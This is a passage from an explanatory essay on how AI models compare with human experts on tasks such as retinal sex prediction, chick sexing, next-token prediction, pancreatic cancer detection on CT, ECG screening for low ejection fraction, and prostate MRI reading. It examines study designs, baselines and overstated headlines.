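Delavari and colleagues describe the people they taught as "on par" with their network. That is accurate for the public collection, where the network scored 0.66, but slightly overstates their performance on the hospital photographs, where it scored 0.73. The lesson closed between two thirds and all of the gap with the network, so most of the network's lead came from practice.

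But this network was weak because it had seen so few photographs. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from few examples*, trained ten others with similar training that did about as well, with a median score of 0.69 according to Delavari and colleagues. Google's network, trained on far more photographs, reached 0.97. Teaching raised people's AUC by 0.14 but left them 0.31 below Google's network, though this comparison is rough because the people and the network judged different photographs. In the quiz, people ended up at most 0.06 above guessing and 0.35 below the network they were compared with there.

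The cues in the Vancouver lesson were also too weak for anyone to do much better. The largest of the five differences, in the number of points where vessels meet or end, was 0.30 standard deviations in the set of 400 photographs. By the same formula, a person who counted these points exactly and used no other cue would have an AUC of 0.58. If the five cues were independent, a person who measured them all exactly and combined them perfectly would reach 0.65. Four of the five describe the same vessels and must overlap a good deal, so the highest achievable AUC is probably lower.

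The people in the experiment scored 0.66. Either they learned something extra from the practice pairs, or the photographs in their test differed more than the 400 did. Either way, they seem to have learned about all there was to learn from the lesson.

### Learning to sex chicks

Delavari and colleagues compare their result to a well-known experiment on sexing newly hatched chicks. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money to feed them, but the sexes look almost identical for the first month. Professional sexers sort up to 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy by glancing at a bump the size of a pinhead inside the vent. The skill was said to take years to learn.

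Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked a man who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years to circle the critical area in 18 photographs. They noticed that the bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. People with no experience averaged 60.5% correct on the same 18 photographs before reading the sheet and 84% afterwards. A comparison group that took the test twice without instruction went from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals averaged 72%.

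Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job, which also takes skilled hands. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a sexer handling a live chick can press on the bump to make its shape clearer.

But the instructed novices made the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual photographs rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. (A correlation of 1 would mean the groups' scores rose and fell together perfectly from one photograph to the next.) This is good evidence that the novices had learned the cue professionals use.

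In the retina quiz, by contrast, people's confidence about individual photographs did not correlate significantly with the network's. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's patterns of error and uncertainty. The quiz players matched neither the network's accuracy nor its patterns of error and uncertainty, so the angle between the veins is probably a small part of what the network uses.

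The chick experiment supports the idea that the hard part of an unfamiliar visual task can be finding the cue. None of the five professionals remembered seeing a diagram during training; they had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work. Once someone has identified the cue and written it down, others can learn it in a minute.

Retinal cues are much harder to use. According to Biederman and Shiffrar, people easily see whether a contour is convex or concave but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths and degrees of curvature. Men's and women's retinas differ only by degree in vessel length, vein angle and brightness, and they overlap so much on the cues Delavari and colleagues measured that even someone who judged those cues perfectly would often get the person's sex wrong.

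A 15-minute lesson provides little practice compared with the professionals' careers. The professionals estimated that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best level. At about a million birds a year, that is practice on the scale of the 1.78 million photographs that Google's network learned from, and nobody in either retinal study had nearly as much.

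### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish what a creature knows, its *competence*, from what it does when tested, its *performance*. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction.

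Sometimes a subject still fails even when the test allows for other obstacles. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language, in case the shape of the throat was all that kept chimpanzees from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but no grammar, which makes it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison between people and a machine fairer: putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it. For example, some image classifiers that have to choose from a fixed list of labels give patterns of visual noise absurd-looking labels such as "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose under the same kind of limit, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

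Another of Firestone's examples resembles the retina case, but here the machines lacked the relevant training. Many image networks classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, and some researchers took this as a deep difference from human vision. When others trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't help identify the objects, the networks learned to go by shape. Such networks could have learned this all along, but their earlier training had never required it, just as ophthalmologists' training has never required them to tell a patient's sex from a retina.

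The distinction doesn't fit the ophthalmologists perfectly. Before the lesson, they were more like English speakers listening to Mandarin, Firestone's example of people who really do lack the relevant knowledge. A better test would not have revealed hidden knowledge. But English speakers can learn Mandarin if they are taught. A score of 52% before any teaching measures what people currently know, and finding out what they could learn requires teaching them.

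Fatigue can also limit how well people do. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired. The Vancouver participants judged 250 pairs of photographs in all.

### Predicting the next word

Language models are the clearest example of machines that beat people at a narrow task but are worse at the ordinary skill that seems to depend on it. They learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. People also anticipate words as they read, but they rarely have to name the exact next token.

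Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) turned next-token prediction into a game in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Players guessed each token of a passage from the web before seeing the real one. The 60 players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player.

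The comparison is slightly unfair to the players, who had not studied how the models divide text into tokens. Counting only tokens that are whole words narrowed the gap considerably. In a second experiment, people saw two possible next tokens and said how likely each was. They again did worse than a small model, GPT-2-small, though this may be partly because people are poor at putting numbers on their confidence.

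These small models wrote much less coherent text than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that to write coherently, a model only has to find one reasonable continuation, while to predict text well it has to know how likely all the plausible ones are. Those likelihoods depend on many details that don't affect whether a text makes sense. The models were therefore superhuman at prediction, the task they were trained on, but not even competent by human standards at the broader skill of writing. Current large models are good at both, so the contrast is easiest to see in the small, older ones.

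Practice made little difference in this game. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Five hours is a short time to practice, although people have also been reading for most of their lives.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the models' lead to the amount of text they are trained on and to their better memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while the model Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is also more likely than a person to retain facts, such as the town where Elvis Presley was born, and it has access to the exact wording of a passage thousands of words earlier. When a text repeats a long passage, models, unlike people, predict the repeated words almost perfectly.

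Some of the evidence comes from putting human limits on models, as Firestone recommends. Models' predictions match people's reading times better when the models have trained on less text or have limited access to earlier words. So the models' advantage comes partly from practice and partly from a kind of memory that people can't gain through practice.

### Whether the remaining gap would close

The same could be true of the retina. But brief teaching left people far below the best networks, so some of the networks' advantage may be real. Dieck and colleagues take this view, and suggest that their network uses features still unknown or even inconceivable to us.

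The lessons left out some known differences between women's and men's retinas. The Japanese team's regression on measured features reached 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the people taught in Vancouver. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later paper by the same team, lists several of these features. Women's retinas have higher green and blue intensities, a more oval optic disc and an upper artery that runs closer to the fovea. A longer lesson could include them. The 0.78 may be somewhat inflated, because according to Delavari and colleagues the team tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. The regression also used exact measurements, which a person looking at a photograph doesn't have.

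It is also unclear how much people would gain from longer practice. In the thyroid study, working through 3,000 cases raised the readers' average AUC only from 0.68 to 0.71. But those readers studied on their own and already knew something about the task. The chick sexers, who sorted a million birds a year and had experts check their work, kept improving for years.

Neither retinal study comes close to testing the limit of what people can learn. The Vancouver lesson came from a network that scored no higher than 0.73, so people could hardly have learned from it to reach 0.97. Dieck and colleagues had a much better network but extracted little more than one angle from it.

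Even so, some of the gap would probably remain with better teaching. The known cues are many weak differences of degree, which software can measure and add up more precisely than a person can by eye. Finding out how much of the gap would remain requires a longer experiment, in which people practice on thousands of labeled photographs over several months and then take the same test as a strong network.

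## Useful predictions that doctors seldom attempt

Some predictions that doctors are not trained to make could help patients, unlike telling a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Doctors often don't attempt them because a better test already gives the answer. Cardiologists who want to know how well a heart is pumping order an ultrasound, so they have little reason to estimate it from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A model that can do so could detect weak pumping in patients for whom nobody would have ordered an ultrasound.

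| Prediction | How doctors usually get the answer | Correct answer in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer on a CT scan without contrast dye | CT scan with contrast dye | Tissue examined after surgery, or two years of follow-up |
| Pancreatic cancer on a CT scan taken before diagnosis | They wait until a tumor is visible | Later diagnosis, or at least three years without one |
| Swelling at the center of the retina, from a flat photograph | Depth scan of the retina | Thickness measured on a depth scan |
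| Genetic subtype of bowel cancer, from a standard slide | Laboratory test on the tumor | Laboratory test |
| Weak pumping of the heart, from an ECG | Ultrasound of the heart | Ultrasound |

All of these are recorded labels. The tasks fall between practiced and unpracticed because doctors know the disease and have seen many images of the same kind, but they rarely look for the disease in those images and seldom learn whether they would have been right.

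### Pancreatic cancer without contrast dye

Doctors usually find pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common pancreatic cancer, too late to operate. To look for this cancer, they order a CT scan with a dye in the patient's blood, which makes a tumor easier to see. Hospitals also do many CT scans without dye, for instance to look for lung disease, and these often show the pancreas. Radiologists have long thought it impossible to identify the cancer on scans without dye.

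In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe PANDA, a model that detects pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye. They trained it on scans of 3,208 patients from one center in Shanghai. A radiologist outlined the tumors on scans taken with dye, and software transferred the outlines to the same patients' scans without dye. PANDA could therefore learn to locate tumors on images where a radiologist could not have outlined them reliably.

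The researchers then gave 33 radiologists 291 scans taken without dye. Of the patients, 108 had the cancer, 67 had some other lesion and 116 were healthy. A third of the radiologists specialized in pancreatic imaging, a third were generalists and a third were still in training. They had read an average of 510 pancreatic CT scans in the previous year, but Cao and colleagues say that radiologists aren't systematically trained to find or diagnose these lesions without dye.

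PANDA had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 97.3% for the cancer. The radiologists' averages were 34.1 and 6.3 percentage points lower, and some trainees found only 17% to 35% of the cancers. On the easier question of whether the pancreas had any lesion, the radiologists' sensitivity was about 80% and their specificity about 93%. The radiologists did far better than guessing, so the task was possible for people, unlike eye doctors who tried to tell sex from the retina without being taught how.

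Cao and colleagues say PANDA did better because it learned from the transferred outlines and confirmed diagnoses, which no radiologist gets as training, and because networks are more sensitive than human eyes to slight differences in gray. More practice might make up for the difference in training, but perhaps not the difference in sensitivity. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to teach radiologists with the same outlines, which they did not do.

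In a second reader study, 15 pancreatic specialists from the Shanghai center read scans of the same 291 patients, this time taken with dye. PANDA, still using scans without dye, had a sensitivity 13.0 points higher than theirs, and the difference in specificity was not significant. So more than half of PANDA's 34.1-point lead in sensitivity disappeared when the readers were all specialists and had the kind of images they were used to.

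The remaining 13 points are evidence that PANDA can beat experts at their own work, though the test favored it somewhat. The patients came from the center that had supplied its training scans, and the specialists were told only each patient's age and sex. The researchers also compared PANDA with the hospital's own second-reader reports, whose writers knew the patient's history and other test results. PANDA named the type of lesion correctly 79.6% of the time, and the researchers claim only that this was not meaningfully worse than the reports.

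### Pancreatic cancer before a tumor is visible

A harder version of the task is to find the cancer on scans that radiologists have already passed as normal. In *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues (2026) tested a model called REDMOD, which measures 40 features of the pancreas, mostly related to texture. The test set had 63 scans from patients later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and 430 from people who were not.

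REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the scans from future cancer patients, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists reading the same kind of scan flagged 38.9%. On scans from more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68.0% and radiologists flagged 23.0%.

Radiologists are trained to find pancreatic tumors, but they get almost no practice at this, because they may never learn which normal-looking scans came from future cancer patients. The choice of scans also matters. The test contained no cancer that a radiologist had noticed at the time, so the 38.9% says little about how well radiologists find pancreatic cancer in general. (It does suggest that some of the signs were visible to a person who was looking for them.)

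REDMOD also raised more false alarms than the radiologists, with a specificity of 81.1% compared with their 92.2%, according to Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*. At those rates, REDMOD would catch about 46 of the 63 cancers and wrongly flag about 81 of the 430 healthy people. The radiologists would catch about 25 cancers and wrongly flag about 34 healthy people.

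A rough estimate from the bell-curve model used above for the retina quiz suggests that much of REDMOD's lead comes from a lower threshold for flagging cancer. The radiologists' specificity of 92.2% puts their cut-off 1.42 standard deviations above the center of the healthy curve, and their sensitivity of 38.9% puts it 0.28 above the center of the cancer curve. The centers are therefore 1.42 − 0.28 = 1.14 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.79 for the radiologists, compared with REDMOD's actual AUC of 0.82.

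By the same method, a REDMOD set to match the radiologists' specificity would catch between 45% of the cancers (estimated from its AUC) and 53% (estimated from its reported sensitivity and specificity). That is more than the radiologists' 38.9%, but well short of double. REDMOD keeps more of its advantage on scans from more than two years before diagnosis, where the estimate is about 47%, against 23% for the radiologists, although there were few such scans.

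BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, announced the result as "More accurate than radiologists". This is probably false if accuracy means the share of answers that are right. The published rates imply that REDMOD was right on about 80% of the 493 test scans and the radiologists on about 85%. REDMOD did have higher sensitivity, but on a task that radiologists don't practice, with scans chosen because an earlier reader had seen nothing wrong.

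EMJ's headline *AI Outperforms Radiologists in Pancreatic Cancer Detection* is about a different study, PANORAMA, in which the radiologists read scans with dye, as they do at work. A reader who saw only the two headlines couldn't tell that only PANORAMA tested radiologists on their own job.

### Swelling of the retina from a flat photograph

In diabetic macular edema, fluid thickens the center of the retina and damages sight. Doctors use optical coherence tomography, the depth scan described earlier, to help decide on treatment, but it costs too much to use on everyone with diabetes. Screening programs mostly take ordinary photographs, which don't show thickness directly, so graders look for hard exudates, deposits left by leaking blood vessels, near the center of the retina.

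Hard exudates in a fundus photograph are a poor substitute for a depth scan in detecting diabetic macular edema. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which only 42% of patients with hard exudates had edema on a depth scan, and another in which a third of eyes with edema had no hard exudates in the photograph.

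Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network to detect retinal edema using 6,039 eye photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. Doctors had measured the thickness of each retina on a depth scan of the same eye, and 250 micrometers or more at the center counted as edema. The network received only the photographs, not the scans. On 1,033 new photographs, it had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. Three American retinal specialists had about the same sensitivity, 82% to 85%, but a specificity of only 45% to 50%. The network's sensitivity was 96% when the researchers matched its specificity to the specialists'.

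The specialists are practiced at looking for exudates in retinal photographs, but not at estimating retinal thickness from them. The headline figures therefore show that the network outperformed a rule of thumb that specialists apply, which is a weaker result than outperforming their judgment when they have the depth scan. The paper accordingly concludes that the network was more accurate than "manual grading using expert-derived rules". The specialists might do better if they spent a few months estimating thickness from photographs and then checking the depth scans, but nobody has tested this.

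A second test used 990 photographs from American patients, taken with another camera and graded by certified screeners. Sensitivity was lower than in the first test, at 57% for the network and 55% for the screeners. Specificity was 91% for the network and 79% for the screeners, so the network again raised fewer false alarms. The definition of edema also differed from the first test, so these results are useful mainly for comparing the network with the screeners.

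The researchers also tested which part of the photograph contained the information. They trained new networks on images with everything blacked out except a small circle. A circle around the fovea with a radius of one optic disc diameter gave an AUC above 0.85, close to the 0.89 for the whole photograph. The signal is therefore mostly where the swelling is, so the networks are less likely to be relying on shortcuts such as cues from the camera or the edge of the picture.

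### A tumor's genetic subtype from a slide

In some bowel cancers, faulty DNA repair lets mutations build up in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. This is called microsatellite instability. Doctors use it to help decide who should get immunotherapy, and it can be a sign of Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer. Laboratories test for it by analyzing the tumor's DNA or staining for the repair proteins.

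Pathologists already look at a standard slide of the tumor under the microscope. According to *Deep Learning of Histopathological Features for the Prediction of Tumour Molecular Genetics* (2021), tumors with the fault tend to contain immune cells and mucus, and their cells look less like normal tissue. Pathologists therefore have some evidence of whether a tumor has the fault, but they don't need to decide from the slide when a laboratory test can provide the answer.

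In *Deep learning model for the prediction of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer* (2021), Rikiya Yamashita and colleagues asked five gastrointestinal pathologists to make this prediction for 40 cases. The pathologists' average AUC was 0.605, and the model's was 0.865. Both figures are uncertain because there were so few cases. The 95% confidence interval was 0.453 to 0.757 for the pathologists, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and 0.735 to 0.995 for the model. On a larger set of slides from elsewhere, the model's AUC was only 0.779.

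Newer models are much better. *Deepath-MSI*, a study with 5,070 slides from seven groups of patients, reports an AUC of 0.98. With the cut-off set for 95% sensitivity, the model's specificity was 92%. The relevant comparison for such a model is with the laboratory test rather than with pathologists, because the test is what clinics would otherwise use. The researchers propose using the model to decide which tumors need that test. If 150 of 1,000 tumors had the fault, then at those rates the model would send about 210 of the 1,000 to the laboratory and miss seven or eight of the 150.

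### Weak hearts and the EAGLE trial

The *ejection fraction* is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that the heart pushes out with each beat. In a healthy heart, it is more than half. A low ejection fraction is treatable but often goes undiagnosed because the early symptoms are vague, as Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. Doctors measure it with an ultrasound of the heart, or echocardiogram. They read ECGs mainly to look for other problems, such as an irregular rhythm or a heart attack.

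In a randomized trial called EAGLE, the Mayo Clinic tested software that estimates from an ECG whether a patient's ejection fraction is low. The trial enrolled adults without known heart failure who had an ECG between August 2019 and March 2020. The software analyzed every participant's ECG, but only clinicians on teams assigned to the AI group received the results (*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*).

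When the software flagged a patient, the clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram. Clinicians could decline, but they got a reminder if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason (*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*). Yao, McCoy and colleagues (2019) had worked out the wording of the report and the alert with several groups of physicians (*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*).

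Yao's team published the results in 2021. The trial covered 22,641 patients and 120 primary care teams with 358 clinicians.

| | Usual care | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| The same, patients the software flagged | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Had an echocardiogram, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Had an echocardiogram, patients the software flagged | 38.1% | 49.6% |

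The alerts led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, a statistically significant increase, while the overall number of echocardiograms hardly changed. The extra scans also seem to have been worthwhile. Among flagged patients, an additional 11.5% had an echocardiogram and an additional 5.0% got a diagnosis, or roughly four diagnoses for every ten extra scans. The scans of flagged patients that clinicians ordered without an alert had about the same yield.

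EAGLE compared care with and without the software. No cardiologist tried to predict ejection fraction from the ECGs, so the study had no human baseline in the sense used here. The result therefore doesn't show whether the software outperforms experts, but it is much better evidence of usefulness than a reader study would be.

Tsai, Lin and colleagues ran a similar trial with hospital inpatients in Taiwan, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025). According to a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, the alerts mainly led to more consultations with cardiologists, and the echocardiograms found more disease without any rise in overall imaging.

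### Checking an alert with a second test

Suppose the software predicts a low ejection fraction from an ECG that looks normal to the doctor. Looking at the ECG again won't help, because the doctor doesn't know what sign to look for and may not be able to see it. But the doctor can check the prediction, without understanding how the software made it, by ordering an echocardiogram. This measures ejection fraction by a separate method, and cardiologists are trained to read it. If the ejection fraction is normal, the prediction was wrong, and if it is low, the patient can start treatment.

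Following up a prediction with a second test works when that test is more reliable than the prediction and cheap enough to use on everyone flagged. This is harder for rarer diseases. Cao and colleagues estimate that about 13 in 100,000 adults have pancreatic cancer. An upgraded version of PANDA had a specificity of 99.9%, not counting false alarms that turned out to be other disease in or near the pancreas. In 100,000 people, it would still raise about 100 false alarms while detecting 11 cancers, so doctors would have to examine about ten people to confirm one cancer. Ten such examinations cost between $1,264 and $1,685 in Shanghai, which may be acceptable for a cancer this deadly. REDMOD, with a specificity of 81.1%, would raise almost 19,000 false alarms in the same 100,000 people, so its developers plan to use it only on patients at high risk.

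REDMOD's alerts are also hard to verify. If it flags a pancreas that looks normal and a second scan also looks normal, the alert may be false or the cancer may still be too small to see. Doctors can only find out by following the patient over time. Mayo Clinic, where REDMOD was developed, is now running a study that follows patients at elevated risk and records false positives as well as early detections.

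If doctors order a second test only after an alert, the model's negative results also go unchecked. In EAGLE this did little harm, since clinicians could still order an echocardiogram for any patient who worried them. It matters more for bowel tumors if a negative result means that the laboratory test never happens. The seven or eight missed patients in the example above would lose a chance at the right treatment, and nobody would find out. Hospitals could estimate how often this happens by sending the laboratory a random sample of the tumors with negative results.

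### Benefit without beating the experts

A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has used PANDA since November 2024 on CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. By early 2026 the model had analyzed more than 180,000 scans and helped find about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage, as Wang reports in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*. Zhu Kelei, who heads the pancreatic department, told Wang that the model can't compare to a pancreatic specialist, but that it had saved these patients' lives.

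The two statements are compatible, because a model can be worse than the best specialist and still be valuable if it is used on scans the specialist would never see. The patients had come in with complaints such as bloating or nausea and had not initially seen a pancreatic specialist. Several of their scans had raised no concern until PANDA flagged them. Without PANDA, no one would have searched for pancreatic cancer in such patients. Diane Simeone, an American pancreatic surgeon, told Wang that some of the tumors in the 2023 study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists, but that PANDA could be a useful backstop where specialists are scarce.

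These predictions also create false alarms and extra work. PANDA raised about 1,400 alerts in Ningbo. Doctors decided that about 300 patients needed follow-up, and roughly one in twelve of those patients had cancer. The hospital doesn't have enough staff to contact them all. Ajit Goenka, the senior researcher behind REDMOD, warned that false alarms can cause fear and lead to invasive tests.

Whether PANDA has saved lives is also less certain than Zhu suggests. Ningbo has no comparison group, and a patient whose cancer is found earlier will live longer after diagnosis even if treatment makes no difference. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, found no evidence yet that using AI on pancreatic scans improves survival or leads to diagnosis at an earlier stage. EAGLE has a comparison group, but its researchers counted diagnoses within 90 days. A trial with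 the same design would need to run for years and count hospital admissions and deaths to show that patients were better off.

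## Reading scans against trained specialists

Many radiologists are practiced at reading prostate MRI scans. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) compared one AI with two groups of radiologists. The AI beat those who read the scans for an experiment, but only about equaled those who had read them in ordinary care.

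### How a reader study works

Saha and colleagues collected 10,207 scans made between 2012 and 2021 at centers in the Netherlands and Norway. They used 9,207 to train and tune the AI and kept 1,000 for testing. Radiologists read 400 of the test scans for the reader study. Of those 400 patients, 133 had *clinically significant* cancer, meaning that a pathologist had graded the tissue above the lowest-risk group.

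The same software can score differently on a different mix of patients. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reports that one program had an AUC of 0.813 across 600 men but did significantly worse on those under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor their cancer instead of treating it right away.

PI-CAI had 62 readers from 45 centers in 20 countries, with a median of seven years' experience in prostate MRI. Each read about 100 scans, and a typical scan had 18 readers, according to the protocol for a follow-up study (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*). Earlier comparisons were much smaller. The review *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer* found mostly small groups of patients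 from single centers.

The researchers also have to decide what information each side gets. The PI-CAI readers had the full MRI examination, while the AI was given a shorter version plus the patient's age, prostate volume and level of PSA, a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer. The readers did not have the patient history or advice from colleagues that radiologists have at work. They scored each scan from 1 to 5 on the standard PI-RADS scale, where a 3 or higher usually leads to a biopsy.

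The reference standard was based on tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up, so a cancer that every reader missed still counted as an error for each of them if it was found two years after the scan.

Finally, the researchers should set a rule for declaring a winner before they see the results. PI-CAI tested first for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the AI is not worse than the radiologists by more than a chosen margin, here 0.05. The AI passes if the 95% confidence interval for its lead lies entirely above −0.05. If the interval also lies entirely above zero, the AI is *superior*. The AI led by 0.91 to 0.86, and the interval began at 0.02, so it passed both tests.

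A model can be non-inferior and still score lower than the specialists. The six-site study described earlier, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, accepted a difference of 10 percentage points, so its software counted as non-inferior even though the radiologists had the higher AUC.

### One AI, two verdicts

For the second comparison, Saha and colleagues used all 1,000 test scans and the readings that radiologists had made when the patients came in.

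| | Experiment | Routine care |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 400 | 1,000 |
| Help available to radiologists | None from history or colleagues | Patient history and colleagues |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 89.4% | 96.1% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| AI at the same sensitivity | 50.4% fewer false positives | Specificity of 68.9% |
| Reported verdict | AI superior | Non-inferiority not confirmed |

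The AI's lead in the experiment was large enough to matter to patients. At their average rate, the radiologists would raise about 113 false alarms among the 267 men without significant cancer, compared with about 56 for the AI.

The result for routine care is harder to interpret. The two specificities differed by a tenth of a percentage point, and the confidence interval for the difference began at −0.04, inside the margin of 0.05, which would usually establish non-inferiority. Yet the paper's abstract says that non-inferiority "was not confirmed" and then calls the AI comparable to the standard of care. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* repeated the first description, and the organizers' own summary, Grand Challenge's *Primary Outcomes Published in The Lancet Oncology*, used the second. On either description, the AI didn't beat routine care,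 so Radboudumc's headline that AI detects prostate cancer better than radiologists is true only of the experiment.

According to OR Manager (2024), the researchers attribute the difference to patient history and consultation with colleagues. That is plausible, but the published figures also suggest another cause. On the 400 scans, the AI found about 96% of the cancers at a specificity of 57.7%, and on all 1,000, it found 96.1% at 68.9%. Since this was the same AI, the 400 scans were probably harder than the rest, and easier scans must account for some of the radiologists' better performance in routine care.

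Easier scans can't fully explain why the radiologists did better in routine practice than in the experiment. On the larger set, specificity was 11 points higher for both the AI and the radiologists, but only the radiologists' sensitivity was higher, by 7 points. Access to patients' histories and to colleagues may explain the rest, but so may the choice of radiologists, since the routine readings came from four specialized centers and the experiment drew on 45 centers of all kinds.

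The answer key may also have favored the routine radiologists, as it did in the six-site study, though probably less, because three to five years of follow-up will catch many of the cancers they missed. Some prostate tumors grow slowly, however, and could still go undetected in that time.

In PANORAMA, the study of pancreatic scans mentioned earlier, the AI was also significantly better than experienced radiologists at detecting cancer on standard CT scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Pancreatic Cancer Detection*. The researchers tested the AI on 1,130 patients from five centers and compared it with radiologists on 391 of them.

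### The 2026 study of prostate scans

PI-CAI's training and test scans came from the same small group of centers. In October 2026, Saha's team published a test of a newer AI on patients from other centers. Hall (2026) describes the test in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*. The newer AI is a single algorithm that takes four to seven minutes per scan, while the first combined five algorithms and took half an hour. The newer AI was trained on more than 18,000 scans from 14 countries.

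The researchers tested the AI on scans from three clinical trials. Its AUC was 0.86 for 476 men with suspected cancer in 11 countries, 0.89 for 1,108 men screened in Stockholm and 0.84 for 390 men screened in and around London. So the AI works outside the centers that trained it, though perhaps not quite as well as in PI-CAI, where its AUC was 0.91.

The comparison with radiologists looks even more favorable, but the radiologists' figures are estimates based on the 62 readers in PI-CAI. Nobody measured radiologists on these scans. The AI agreed with the final diagnosis for 83% of the men with suspected cancer, against an estimated 67.4% for radiologists. In the London group, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%. In PI-CAI, a reader agreed with the correct diagnosis on 89.5% of the scans with significant cancer and 58.1% of the others. The protocol assumes that 30% of the men with suspected cancer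 have it, which gives an estimate for that group of 0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1%, or about 67.5%.

The choice of cut-off also favors the AI. The radiologists' estimate for men with suspected cancer uses a PI-RADS score of 3, a cautious threshold that produces many false alarms, while the protocol specifies the cut-off that best balances sensitivity and specificity for the AI. In a simulation by Saha and colleagues, a mediocre AI with an AUC of 0.75 agreed with the diagnosis 70.0% of the time at the balanced cut-off, about as often as a nearly perfect AI with an AUC of 0.99 did (69.9%) when its specificity was set to match the radiologists'. So a lead of 15 points in agreement could come largely from the cut-off.

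Agreement with the diagnosis is an especially poor measure in the London group. According to the protocol, 4% of the men there have significant cancer, so a program that called every scan clear would agree about 96% of the time.

The researchers chose agreement because many of the men had no confirmed diagnosis. Men with a clear scan don't usually have a biopsy, and 33% of the men with suspected cancer, 67% of the Stockholm group and 59% of the London group had no biopsy or follow-up result. For these men, the correct answer was a panel label, meaning that at least two specialist radiologists had agreed there was no significant cancer. To calculate the AUCs, the researchers planned to assume that about 3% of these men did have a significant cancer, and to adjust that chance for each man's age and PSA. They would then fill in the missing diagnoses at random 100 times and average the results.

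With a stricter cut-off, the AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists in Stockholm but led to more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found about as many cancers with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. The researchers concluded that the AI was comparable to standard care, which is a fair summary but a much weaker claim than readers would expect from the agreement figures. They also recommended that hospitals test such systems on their own patients before relying on them.

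All of these scans were already on file. MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (June 2026) reported the launch of an international trial to test whether AI can match expert radiologists.

### Breast screening with AI

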